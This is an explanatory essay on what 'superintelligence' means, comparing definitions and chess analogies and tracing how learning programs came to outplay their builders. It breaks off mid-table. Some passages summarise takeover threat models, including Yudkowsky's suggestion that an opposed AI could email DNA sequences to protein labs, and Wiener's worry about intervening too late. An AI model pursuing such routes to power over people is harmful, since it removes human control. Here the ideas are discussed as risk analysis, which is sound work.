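# Would a superintelligent system outpace human programmers in every domain? The meaning of superintelligence and the chess comparison

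## The claim and the comparisons behind it

Superintelligence usually means a hypothetical AI system that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive domains. A domain here is any class of problems on which one can compare performance, such as chess, software engineering or persuasion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term its best-known definition in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The term often appears alongside the claim that such a system would outperform people, including expert programmers, in every domain, and by so much that a person competing with it would be like a toddler playing chess against a grandmaster.

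The claim is partly true by definition, because a system counts as a superintelligence only if it is far better than people at nearly everything. The comparisons describe what that gap would be like if it existed, but they do not show whether anyone can build such a system.

### Three claims in one

The statement that AI would outmatch its programmers at everything contains three claims, which need different evidence:

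- A machine can surpass its builders, the people who design and train it.
- A machine can surpass software engineers, the people who write and maintain programs for a living, at their own work.
- A machine can surpass people in every other domain too.

The least controversial claim is that a machine can surpass its builders. AISafety.info, an introductory website on the subject, notes that people already make bulldozers stronger than themselves and aeroplanes faster than themselves, and argues that there are good reasons to think machines can eventually surpass people in general problem-solving too. Extending the point from strength to thinking needs a separate argument, but chess is at least one example of a machine outthinking people. Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost to IBM's Deep Blue computer in 1997, wrote in Fortune (2017) that machines were now doing things that people do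 not know how to teach them.

In February 2026, the economics writer Noah Smith predicted that AI-written programs would never be perfect but would be consistently much better than anything people could write, at a tiny fraction of the price (Smith, 2026, *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*). Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, made a broader claim in November 2026, writing that a lack of intelligence is no longer what keeps AI models from greatly surpassing humanity in every field. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) reported that he attributed the remaining gaps to specialist know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation. Wang's company is building such models, and the know-how and experimentation he sets aside may be a large part of being good at a field.

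None of the three claims implies another. A chess program can beat everyone who worked on it and be unable to write code, and a system could write better software than any engineer and still be a poor negotiator. Anyone who argues from success in one domain to success in all of them needs a reason to expect that a system with one ability will also have the others.

This is easy to miss because the word "programmers" has two senses. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, writes in *Will our human intuition be a match for true artificial intelligence?* that a team of programmers and grandmasters distilled their knowledge of chess into Deep Blue. Those programmers were building an AI system. Smith's forecast concerns software engineers, most of whom have never built one. The blogger Scott Alexander uses both senses in his 2016 *Superintelligence FAQ*. In one passage, a person orders an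 AI to cure cancer in the way that "I, your programmer" would want, meaning the person who built the AI. In another, Alexander takes Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous designer of Bitcoin, as a lower bound on the harm that "superintelligent programmers" could do, and there the word means anyone or anything that writes software.

A system can surpass its builders at chess without any skill at programming, so a reader who confuses the two senses will mistake old evidence about games for evidence about software. The two groups overlap at AI companies, where the builders are largely software engineers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says it is handing a growing share of its development work to AI, according to Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence*. There, a system that surpassed software engineers would also surpass its builders at much of the work of building it.

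### The kinds of system involved

A chess engine is a program that chooses chess moves. In the classic design, as CSIRO describes it, the engine builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position, in which each level (a "ply") is a single move by one player. An evaluation function then scores the positions by features such as the strength of the pieces and the safety of the king. Deep Blue searched 200 million positions per second this way. Most of today's comparisons use Stockfish, an engine that anyone can download for free.

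Chess engines are narrow systems, which work in a single domain, while general systems work across many. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* quotes a 2014 passage in which Bostrom draws this contrast. He observes that chess programs outperform people at chess, much as calculators do at arithmetic and bats do at interpreting sonar, but that the deeper issues arise only with machines general enough to substitute for people in every domain.

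Today's general systems are mostly language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude. These programs learn from very large quantities of text to predict what comes next, and can then answer questions, translate or write code. An AI agent is a language model that takes actions over many steps, for instance by writing a program, running it and correcting the errors. Smith describes an agent simply as a program that keeps applying AI until a task is complete.

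Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, to compare all these systems with one another and with people. Scores can rise quickly. The best models of early 2023 did little better than random guessing on science questions that require a lot of reasoning, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports that later models outscored experts with doctorates. But benchmarks cover a selective sample of tasks. Smith points out in *Superintelligence is already here, today* that well-known ones such as ARC-AGI and Humanity's Last Exam concentrate on things that computers could not do in 2021. They show how quickly machines are closing those gaps, but leave out tasks that computers had long done better than people and anything nobody has turned into a test.

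A system can be more general than another and still be worse at a particular task. IBM's *An Atari game from 1979 “wrecked” ChatGPT in chess* discusses a game in which ChatGPT lost to a 46-year-old console program that looks only one or two moves ahead. The console program can only play chess, while ChatGPT can also discuss the game's history and draft letters. The result is old for this field and is weak evidence about current models. Even at the time, an expert IBM interviewed thought there was a simple fix, which was to let the model write code and give it a notepad for planning. A general system with those tools doesn't need to be good at chess itself, because it can write a program that is, or use an existing one.

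### What the comparisons are for

The comparison to a toddler facing a grandmaster is common and has no identifiable first author. *Just how good are modern chess computers*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar comparison by translating chess strength into football ability at different ages. Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human player in history, becomes an average high-school footballer, the 2016 version of Stockfish becomes a college star, and the narrator explains all this to a toddler. Such comparisons convey the size of a gap in skill, but the toddler version exaggerates it because a toddler does not understand the game at all, including how the pieces move.

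Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, used an older child in his comparison. In a March 2023 article for TIME, he responded to an open letter that had asked laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. He wrote that the likely result of humanity facing an opposed superhuman intelligence is "a total loss", and he offered three metaphors for it: "a 10-year-old trying to play chess against Stockfish 15", the 11th century fighting the 21st, and *Australopithecus* fighting *Homo sapiens*. A ten-year-old may know the rules and still have no realistic chance. Yudkowsky's concern is the certainty of the outcome, and the child's age is mostly rhetoric, since Carlsen would lose to Stockfish too.

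Both sides in chess start with the same pieces, whereas Yudkowsky's other metaphors bring in unequal resources. People in the 11th century had much the same brains as people today, but a modern army would be certain to defeat them because of its weapons, logistics and accumulated science. Yudkowsky suggests that an AI might acquire comparable advantages by, for example, emailing DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order. Whether that would work depends on biology, laboratories and security, and chess results aren't evidence about any of these.

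Alexander's comparison with lions is about understanding as well as power. Lions are bigger, stronger and faster than people, he writes, yet people keep them in zoos and hold them on the brink of extinction. A tiger's advantage over a lion is only a matter of degree, and enough lions could probably overpower the tigers. Humans, by contrast, are playing a different game, one that no lion can respond to "or even comprehend". Alexander raises the objection that a single person dropped among lions without tools gets torn to pieces. He answers that a superintelligence could use all the civilisation and technology that humans have already built. This answer is reasonable, but it implies that intelligence alone was not enough to dominate lions, and that doing so also took many people, tools and a great deal of time.

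Chess offers a partial check on the idea that the weaker side cannot understand the stronger. Stafford, in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, likens playing a modern engine to "playing chess with God", yet he also describes a study by Strittmatter and colleagues (2020) of 125 years of professional tournaments. The share of moves that match Stockfish's choice has risen steadily, and the rise accelerates among players born after about 1980, who were young enough to learn with strong engines at home. The timing is suggestive and does not prove that the engines caused the improvement. Still, people appear to have learned a good deal from a player they cannot beat, and lions have learned nothing comparable from us. (It helps that an engine will answer any question about a position, as often as one likes, and has nothing to hide.)

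The animal comparisons also give less support to the word "every" than they seem to. Smith notes that chimpanzees beat people at some tests of working memory and that his pet rabbit distinguishes sounds far better than he does. Humans took over the planet despite these weaknesses. If AI follows the same pattern, it could dominate people while remaining worse than they are at a number of things, so the conclusion that most worries these writers does not require the broadest of the three claims.

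Yudkowsky used the comparison between Einstein and the village idiot to question the everyday scale of intelligence in *My Childhood Role Model*, an essay from May 2008. In everyday life, that scale seems to run from the village idiot at the bottom to Einstein at the top. He argued that on a scale that includes mice, chimpanzees and possible machines, the two men are at almost the same point, because their brains have the same parts and nearly the same design, and that most of the scale lies to the right of both. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter was shown a diagram of this scale at a conference in 2006, he objected that Einstein should be far to the right.

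Alexander uses invented numbers to show how the disagreement affects timing. In his example, machines gain two points a year. If the average person stands at 100 and Einstein at 200, society has fifty years to adjust as machines go from one level to the other. If the average person stands at 98 and Einstein at 100, it has one year. Alexander defends the compressed scale by arguing that some fifty million years of evolution separate the first rat-like creatures from chimpanzees and about five million separate chimpanzees from humans, while the difference between an average person and Einstein required no further evolution.

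Yet evolutionary distance differs from distance in performance, and Alexander himself returned to the problem in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017). Mice cannot play chess, so "mouse level" has no clear meaning there, and the worst human players may be near the bottom of the scale. Chess fits badly with the idea that human abilities fall within a narrow range. By the ratings Stafford gives, a beginner is more than twice as far from Carlsen as Carlsen is from the best engines. Chess ratings predict results and do not measure intelligence, so this hardly refutes Yudkowsky, but it does mean that the chess and Einstein comparisons cannot use the same scale.

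People are also bad at judging how far others can surpass them. The journalist Crowder (2018), who described himself as a mediocre tournament player after 25 years of chess, could not comprehend how grandmasters played, and computers had by then been far outplaying grandmasters for two decades. Yudkowsky's parable *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* makes the same point through Mr. Humman, an amateur who believes he is a top-tier player and dismisses the ratings that show otherwise.

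How far the comparison extends beyond chess depends on why the gap between machines and people in chess is so large. *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* raises the possibility that Stockfish would easily beat Carlsen because people, even Carlsen, are bad at chess. If so, the gap might be smaller in tasks that evolution equipped people for, such as moving through a room or reading a face. But Yudkowsky's 2008 essay suggests that evolution did not equip people for scientific research either, and that Einstein did physics with a brain adapted to hunting deer and arguing over the meat. On that view, science, and presumably programming, could be more like chess than like walking.

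### The position at the end of 2026

Chess engines play far better than any human. General models outperform most people, and on some tasks perhaps everyone, but they remain below ordinary competence on others. According to Outlook India's summary, the International AI Safety Report 2026 describes systems that solve advanced mathematics problems but still make basic errors in projects with many steps. No system is generally accepted as a superintelligence, and there is no agreed technical threshold for one.

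People argued publicly about this question in November 2026 without settling it. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Two days later Elon Musk said that superintelligence had arrived; El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) noted that he named no model and offered no specific evidence. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Mathematicians were still checking the proof when Raj wrote on 23 November, and Bauschard's *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (2026) still described it as claimed on 28 November. A correct proof would be remarkable evidence of ability in mathematics.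 LeCun's objection is about breadth, and it has force only if driving, a partly physical skill, is one of the domains in which a superintelligence must excel.

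## What counts as superintelligence

Definitions of superintelligence differ on what the system must be better at, whom it must be better than, and by how much. Depending on the definition, the claim that a superintelligence would outmatch people at everything can be almost trivial or impossible for any machine to satisfy.

One of the earliest definitions is also one of the most demanding. The statistician Irving John Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, described an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The machine must be better at every intellectual activity, better than the cleverest person, and better by a wide margin. (Good counted the design of machines among these activities, and so expected such a machine to design better ones.)

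Bostrom's definition, which covers "virtually all domains of interest", is looser than Good's. "Virtually" allows a few exceptions, where Good allowed none, and "of interest" excludes tasks nobody cares about. Bostrom also compares the system with "humans" without saying whether he means typical people or the best in each field.

### Better at what

Most definitions cover only cognitive tasks, meaning those that do not require a body. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), most of them at Google DeepMind, make this restriction explicit in *Position*. They wanted a common scale for progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they describe as AI at least as capable as a person at most tasks. They think physical skills make a system more general but are not necessary for AGI. They do require that a system can learn new skills and ask for help when it needs it.

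If physical skills are optional, LeCun's objection about self-driving cars would not disqualify a system. Other definitions are less clear about physical tasks. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) uses "superintelligence" for systems "vastly more capable than humans at virtually all tasks", and does not limit those tasks to cognitive ones. Yet it also objects that an AI could threaten national security and still not qualify as AGI because it cannot fold clothes or drive a car.

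Morris and colleagues expect that the system would have to master a very high share of tasks, but "probably not" 100%, since individual people's abilities are also uneven and we still consider them generally intelligent. They don't give a figure, and any figure would depend on how the tasks are divided. "Virtually all domains" therefore has no exact meaning until someone lists the domains. For example, ordinary chess, blitz chess and chess endgames could be one domain or three, and a system that excels at all of them would get a higher percentage if they counted separately.

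A superintelligence might also do things that no person can do. Morris and colleagues suggest decoding thoughts from brain signals and communicating with animals as examples. Such abilities would be little evidence of how the machine compares with people at work that people already do.

### Better than whom

Morris and colleagues grade a system's performance against adults who have the relevant skill. For example, they compare a system's English writing only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. A "Competent" system performs at least as well as the median person in that group, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, and an "Exceptional" one reaches the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms all humans. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a general system that is superhuman at most cognitive tasks.

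The chess examples in "Levels of AGI" show how strict "all humans" is. The paper places Deep Blue at the Exceptional level and reserves the Superhuman level for later engines such as Stockfish. It calls these placements approximate, but the distinction makes sense because winning one close match against the best player is weaker evidence than beating every player nearly every time.

The result of comparing a system with people can also depend on which tools the people may use. A computer is far better than an unaided person at multiplying long numbers, but no better than a person with a calculator. Similarly, someone with access to Stockfish can play chess just as well as Stockfish. Morris and colleagues leave open which tools to allow and think the answer may vary from task to task. To judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, they suggest comparing it with a driver who has modern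 driver-assistance technology, because that is the realistic alternative.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, deals with this by limiting the human experts to technology available in 2010. It requires much more of a superintelligence than beating the best individual. The system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. It should also finish sooner, perhaps in a tenth of the time or less. With twenty thousand experts, for example, the system would have about a year to improve on 200,000 years of combined human work.

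The group of experts is about as large as a specialised research field or the staff of a large corporation. They can divide the work however they like, so if one brilliant person working alone would get the best result, the machine has to beat that person.

The authors chose 2010 because people can do more as their textbooks, computers and software improve, so a machine that beat everyone this year might fall behind people with next year's tools. In the extreme case, people could build a superintelligence and have it do the task for them, and then no machine could ever count as superintelligent. The authors judge that even tens of thousands of experts with 2010 technology could not build one within the ten years. This seems plausible, although nobody can test it.

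Nobody could run any part of this comparison, because the experts are hypothetical. At best, one could estimate what they would achieve from the record of real research fields. The bar is still useful because it is so high. A system would not meet it by designing a better drug than one chemist could, or by proving a theorem that had defeated one mathematician.

Genewein and colleagues also considered defining superintelligence as "human obsolescence", the point at which a system performs virtually as well alone as it does with the help of a large group of people. They set this definition aside partly because it might be much more demanding, since people may still be able to help a strong AI long after it has overtaken people working without one. They also thought the definition could be misunderstood, because even if people could add nothing to the system's thinking, they would still be needed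 to use it for something they found worthwhile, and in that sense would be far from obsolete.

### Better by how much

Definitions of superintelligence are vaguest about how much better than humans a system must be. Good wrote "far", Bostrom wrote "greatly" and *Superintelligence Strategy* uses "vastly", but none of them gives a number.

A five-step scale from the literature on AI alignment is somewhat more precise. It grades a machine separately in each domain:

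- Subhuman: worse than most humans.
- Par-human: about as good as most humans, better in some places and worse in others.
- Weakly superhuman: better than all humans most of the time, and better than most humans all of the time.
- Strongly superhuman: better than all humans by a significant margin.
- Optimal: impossible to improve on.

On this scale, a superintelligence is either strongly superhuman or optimal in every cognitive domain. The "optimal" grade covers domains such as tic-tac-toe, where nobody can be far better than a competent person. Two careful players always draw, so even a superintelligence that played perfectly could not beat a careful human on the board. In a real-world game, a system with a strong goal of winning might instead sabotage its opponent, but it would then be relying on its superiority in a different and much richer domain.

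The people who use this scale add a test with no numerical margin. Nobody should be able to predict the direction of a superintelligence's mistakes. It might not know exactly how many hydrogen atoms are in the Sun, but a person should not be able to say that its estimate will be 10% too low because hydrogen atoms are light, since it would already have accounted for that. If a person can see a better way for the system to achieve its goal, then either the person has overlooked something or the system is not superintelligent. This test is demanding, and it fits chess well, because a spectator who thinks Stockfish has blundered is nearly always wrong.

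Other definitions require much smaller margins. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) proposes that a superintelligence should beat groups of experts by a statistically significant margin in every family of tasks tested. This is easier to check than "vastly", but statistical significance measures confidence that a difference exists, not how large it is. With enough trials, a system that won 51% of the time would pass.

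*Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) requires even less. It defines a superhuman system in terms of games, in the game-theory sense of any situation whose outcome depends on several parties' choices. The system must outperform a representative human player in at least one game and never do worse than that player in any. Human experts must also judge that its play is not below average. A machine could meet this definition by winning one game and drawing all the others, so the definition covers every domain without requiring the machine to be much better than humans in each.

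At the other extreme, *AI 2027*, a forecast scenario published in 2025, describes a superintelligence that is vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task, according to the news site DIGIT. One way to quantify "vastly" is to treat the gap between an ordinary professional and the best in the field as one unit, then ask how many units separate the best person from the machine. This unit is useful because people in a field usually have a good sense of its size. A software engineer knows what it is like to work with someone exceptional, and can try to imagine a system that is better than that colleague by the same margin.

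The result depends on where one starts measuring. Stockfish's lead over Carlsen is less than half of Carlsen's lead over a beginner, but it is larger relative to Carlsen's lead over an ordinary grandmaster, because that gap is smaller. The method also requires a scale on which distances are meaningful. Chess has one, but it is hard to say what it would be for persuasion or scientific research. Speed is easier to measure, and AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* uses it in defining the "superhuman coder", which must work 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer.

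Bostrom distinguished three ways a system could be superior, of which speed is the simplest. Pablo's *Speed superintelligence*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, summarises this form as a system that can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. Leo and Pablo's *Collective superintelligence* describes a system of many smaller intellects whose combined performance across many general domains vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system. Pablo and Leo's *Quality superintelligence* describes a system that is at least as fast as a typical human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent".

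Corporations are the nearest existing thing to collective superintelligence. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* calls them strong examples of collective intelligence, but notes that Bostrom reserved the term "collective superintelligence" for systems much more powerful than current human groups. Genewein and colleagues' definition reflects this distinction, because it requires a superintelligent machine to outperform an organisation.

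It is less clear that speed and quality are separate. A person with a pencil and enough paper could carry out the steps of any computer program, so in principle a person could do whatever a quality superintelligence does, though far more slowly. But someone else would have to supply the program, and the person following it would not need to understand it. In practice, the two forms still differ. A typical person with a thousand years to think about each move would play much better chess but might still lose to Carlsen. If so, a speed superintelligence could fall short of Bostrom's general definition in domains where people are limited by something other than time.

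### A measure that leaves people out

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who also co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*, had earlier proposed a measure of intelligence that involves no comparison with people. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they condensed psychologists' definitions of intelligence into an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and then expressed this definition mathematically.

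In their framework, an agent interacts with an environment in turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number indicating how well things are going. A game, an exam or a job can all be environments if one can score them. An agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

where:

- π (pi) is the agent, meaning any rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far. It could be a program or a person pressing buttons.
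- μ (mu) is an environment. The sum, Σ, runs over every environment that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on average, and lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight in the total. Each additional bit of complexity halves it.
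- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's final score.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A complicated polynomial also fits the four numbers and gives 58, but an intelligent agent would not predict 58. With these weights, agents that expect simple patterns do better on average.

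An example with only two environments shows how the sum works. The first is Legg and Hutter's game in which someone tosses two fair coins and the player guesses the number of heads. Suppose a perfect record would earn a total reward of 1. One head comes up half the time, and no heads and two heads each come up a quarter of the time, so the best strategy is always to guess one head, which earns an expected reward of 0.5. The second is chess against a fixed opponent, where winning earns 1. Suppose, unrealistically, that the shortest program for the coin game is 3 bits long and the one for chess is 6 bits long. Their weights are then 1/8 and 1/64.

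The first agent is a chess engine that always wins at chess and always answers "two heads" in the coin game. The second is a generalist that plays the coin game perfectly but scores only 0.1 at chess.

| | Coin game (weight 1/8) | Chess (weight 1/64) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | 0.25 × 1/8 = 0.031 | 1 × 1/64 = 0.016 | 0.047 |
| All-rounder | 0.5 × 1/8 = 0.063 | 0.1 × 1/64 = 0.002 | 0.064 |

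The all-rounder scores higher despite being terrible at chess. With realistic program lengths, chess would have a tiny weight, which is why *Universal Intelligence* gives Deep Blue a very low score, below that of a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards. No agent, however intelligent, can have an expected score above 0.5 in the coin game.

Nobody can calculate an agent's true score. Finding K(μ) requires identifying the shortest program that describes the environment. Running all the shorter programs to see what they produce does not work, because some never stop, and no general method can distinguish these from programs that are merely slow. The sum also has infinitely many terms. Legg and Hutter suggested estimating it by generating environments at random, testing the agent in each and weighting the results. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence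 Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) addresses the problem of creating a practical test, which it describes as "not straightforward" because the measure is only asymptotically computable. More computation can bring an estimate closer to the true value, but it can never establish how close the estimate is.

The score also depends on the choice of reference machine, the basic computer that runs the programs. Describing an environment may take few bits in one programming language and many in another. If chess took 3 bits in the example and the coin game took 6, the chess engine would score 0.129 and the all-rounder 0.020, which reverses their order. Legg and Hutter acknowledged this problem and had no complete solution, but they expected it to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machine is simple.

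*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) objects to the weights themselves. It supports relating intelligence to the quality of decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for the mathematical definition. This objection seems fair because the preference for simple environments is a choice, and as the example shows, the weights can determine which agent counts as more intelligent.

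The measure has a maximum, which is the score of an idealised agent called AIXI. AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in, weights each by its simplicity and its fit with past observations, and chooses the action with the highest expected future reward. Nobody can build AIXI, because it requires the same impossible calculations, but Genewein and colleagues use it as the end point of a continuum that runs from human-level AI through superintelligence.

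It is unknown where people fall on this continuum. Legg and Hutter suspected that people might not score especially highly compared with some learning algorithms, since much of the human brain is specialised for processing input from our own senses. So a machine could, in principle, beat people on this measure and still be worse than them at most of the things they care about. Genewein and colleagues point out that the sum could be restricted to tasks of present and future human interest, but a strict restriction would invalidate many of AIXI's optimality guarantees. Rather than apply the measure literally, they use it to support the idea that intelligence comes in degrees, so a precise threshold for superintelligence is unnecessary.

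### Four cases

The table applies the main definitions to a calculator, Stockfish, a leading general model from late 2026, and an imaginary system that performs exactly as well as a human expert in every domain.

| Definition | Calculator | Stockfish | Frontier model, late 2026 | Exactly expert level in everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | No: one activity | No: one activity | No: not all activities | No: matches experts without far surpassing them |
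| Bostrom | No | No | No: too many exceptions | No, though a much faster version might qualify |
| Five-step scale | Optimal at basic arithmetic only | Strongly superhuman at chess only | Varies from subhuman to superhuman | Above par-human, below weakly superhuman |
| Morris and colleagues | Level 0, "No AI" | Level 5, narrow | General, exact level unsettled | Level 3 or 4, general |
| *Universal Intelligence* | Very low | Very low | Unknown | Unknown |
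| Genewein and colleagues | No | No: one domain | No: "not yet general enough" | Between AGI and superintelligence |

None of the four is clearly a superintelligence, although the calculator and Stockfish are each far better than any unaided person at something. Good had already observed that machines are faster and more accurate at routine calculation, while people have more imagination. Morris's scheme places the calculator at Level 0 because it does not classify calculators as AI. This is a little odd, because the scheme is supposed to judge systems by what they can do, not how they do it, and by that standard a calculator is superhuman at arithmetic.

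Frontier models are hard to classify because there is no agreed list of tasks to judge them by. Morris and colleagues placed the ChatGPT of 2023 at "Emerging", the lowest level of general AI, but said that unambiguous classification needs a standardised benchmark, which they did not supply. Later models are much stronger. Genewein and colleagues write that current models are superhuman in many respects but have clear limitations in learning continuously, handling very long tasks and planning robustly. They set AGI at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, so a model can be well beyond any human in some domains and still fall short of AGI.

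Whether an expert-level system outpaces humans depends on which humans it is compared with. No one is an expert in everything, so the system would be far better than any one person in nearly every domain and would only tie in that person's own specialty. It would not be ahead of the best person in any domain. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) calls a system at or beyond expert level in roughly all intellectual tasks "full" AGI. Genewein and colleagues say that such a system would arguably be a form of superintelligence, but a weaker form than the one they mean.

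Such a system might not stay in this category for long. Software is easy to copy and can run faster on better hardware, so thousands of fast copies working together could become a collective or speed superintelligence even if no single copy became smarter. That would depend on how well the copies worked together and how much of the work they could do in parallel.

### What is true by definition

The usual definition of superintelligence includes being better than people in virtually all cognitive domains, so no experiment could refute the claim that a superintelligence would be. If a machine turned out to be worse than people at half of what they do, it would not count as a superintelligence.

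Whether anyone can build such a machine is a separate question. Genewein and colleagues think it unlikely that AI will level off near human intelligence, especially if large groups of AI systems are considered, because computers can copy their memories exactly, share experience and speed up with better hardware. They also call the theoretical case that current methods could reach superintelligence incomplete and inconclusive. Any system would still face physical and logical limits.

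The definition also does not specify how wide the gap would be in each domain. A system might be vastly better than people at predicting protein shapes but only modestly better at negotiating a contract. The toddler comparison suggests an equally enormous gap in every domain, which a definition based on "virtually all domains" does not support.

If a superintelligence had to be strictly better than people in every domain, rather than in virtually all of them, a single tie would disqualify it. A careful person can draw every game of tic-tac-toe, and anyone who knows that the coins are fair can match the best possible strategy in the coin game. No machine could meet the definition, so the claim would be true only because there could never be a counterexample. The five-step scale avoids this problem because optimal performance is enough, even without a win, and *Exploring the Constraints on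 Artificial General Intelligence* avoids it by requiring only that the system is never worse.

Testing could also never confirm superiority in every domain, because there would always be another task to try. Morris and colleagues accept this but argue that, after enough varied tests, any undiscovered failures would be too specialised or unusual to matter in practice.

With "virtually all" in the definition, a superintelligence becomes possible in principle, but the definition no longer implies that it would be better than people at any particular thing. Software engineering could be an exception, and so could building AI systems. An exception for software engineering would be surprising, because the domain is large and valuable and draws on many general abilities, and excluding it would strain the word "virtually". But this argument depends on what software engineering is like, so the definition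 alone doesn't show that a superintelligence would outmatch software engineers.

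## How a program can outplay the people who built it

One objection to the idea that a machine could surpass its builders is that it can only do what they tell it to do. Ada Lovelace raised this objection in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed. She denied that the engine could originate anything, and wrote that it could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". If this limits a machine's skill to that of its builders, a chess program should play no better than the people who wrote it.

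Alan Turing (1950) replied that people can know a set of instructions without knowing everything that follows from them. He blamed the objection on the assumption, common among philosophers and mathematicians, that anyone who learns a fact immediately sees all its consequences. Machines often surprised him, he wrote, because he calculated too little to know what to expect of them, or calculated carelessly, for instance by assuming that the voltage was the same in two places. But this answers only part of the objection, because a machine can surprise its builder without being good at anything.

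Learning better explains how a program can outplay its builders. Turing expected that the teacher of a learning machine would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it. He also addressed an apparent paradox: a machine's rules are supposed to describe everything it will ever do, so it seems that learning could not change them. He answered that some rules stay fixed while others are temporary. In a game-playing program, for example, the builder can write a permanent rule for adjusting the weight given to each feature of a position, and leave the program to find the weights.

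### Wiener and Samuel

Arthur Samuel, a researcher at IBM, built a program of this kind for checkers. In the July 1959 issue of IBM's research journal, he reported that a computer could learn, in eight or ten hours of playing time, to play better than the person who wrote its program. He gave the program the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features that might matter, but not how much weight each deserved.

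Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who wrote *Cybernetics*, used checkers programs as evidence in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* in May 1960. Wiener (1960) rejected the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, and argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". A learning program could stop between games, work out which weights would have fitted its wins better than its losses, and continue with the new weights. Opponents found that tricks that had once beaten it no longer worked.

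Wiener's larger concern was control. He thought that even if people could eventually understand everything a machine did, they might understand it too late to intervene. His example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. This could happen even if the factory were faster than its owner but no more intelligent.

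Samuel replied in *Science* that September that, apart from occasional malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that any intentions a machine seemed to have were its programmer's, or were derived from them by rules the programmer had specified. He therefore did not consider his program original, even though it could beat him.

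Wiener was right that a program can outperform the person who wrote it. Samuel had not thought of his program's winning moves beforehand and could not have come up with them himself. The program and the games it played implied those moves only in the sense that axioms imply a theorem, and mathematicians still get credit for proving theorems.

Samuel was right that his program's goal came from him, although the program could find its own way to reach it. The program scored positions partly by the number of pieces on each side, and he had to specify that having more pieces than the opponent was good. Samuel noted that if he reversed the sign of that term, the program would play "give-away" checkers, and learning would only make it better at giving its pieces away.

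Samuel went too far when he drew a general rule from this. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), published in Fortune, reported his view that people must be smarter than a machine to make one that appears smarter than they are. This confuses skill at building the program with skill at checkers. Samuel did need to know more than his program about programming and about how to make a machine learn, but he did not need to be the better player. He explained his losses by saying that the machine's memory, accuracy and speed let it do in seconds an "unimaginative" analysis that would take a person years. That may well be correct, but it explains how the machine wins, so it is no reason to think that a machine can't outplay the person who built it.

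The checkers result was also more modest than its reputation. Beating a program's author is a much lower standard than beating a champion. University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* calls the program a milestone that never lived up to its billing, and says it left the false impression that checkers was "solved". Wiener himself observed that the learning machines were clumsy in the endgame.

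Samuel and Wiener never agreed about the danger. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, published seventeen years after Wiener's death, Samuel (1981) described Wiener's later fears as an almost paranoid obsession and judged them largely unjustified. That was a fair comment on the computers of the day, but it did not address what would happen if machines became much more capable.

### Searching further than the builder can

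Looking ahead is one way for a program to outplay its builders. In principle, a computer could examine every possible continuation of a game, but Samuel estimated that checkers offers about 10^40 choices of moves. At three choices per billionth of a second, examining them all would take 10^21 centuries. So the program looks only a few moves ahead, scores the positions it reaches with an evaluation function, and works backwards from those scores to choose a move.

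Suppose a chess program is choosing between three moves in a level position, and it searches each move and the opponent's replies. Its builders wrote a simple evaluation function that counts a pawn as 1 point, a knight as 3 and a queen as 9, and adds 0.1 for each extra move available to the program's pieces. Positive scores are good for the program. To keep the example small, assume the opponent has only two replies to each move.

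| Program's move | First reply | Second reply | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes knight | Recaptures the queen: −6 | Overlooks the recapture: +3 | −6 |
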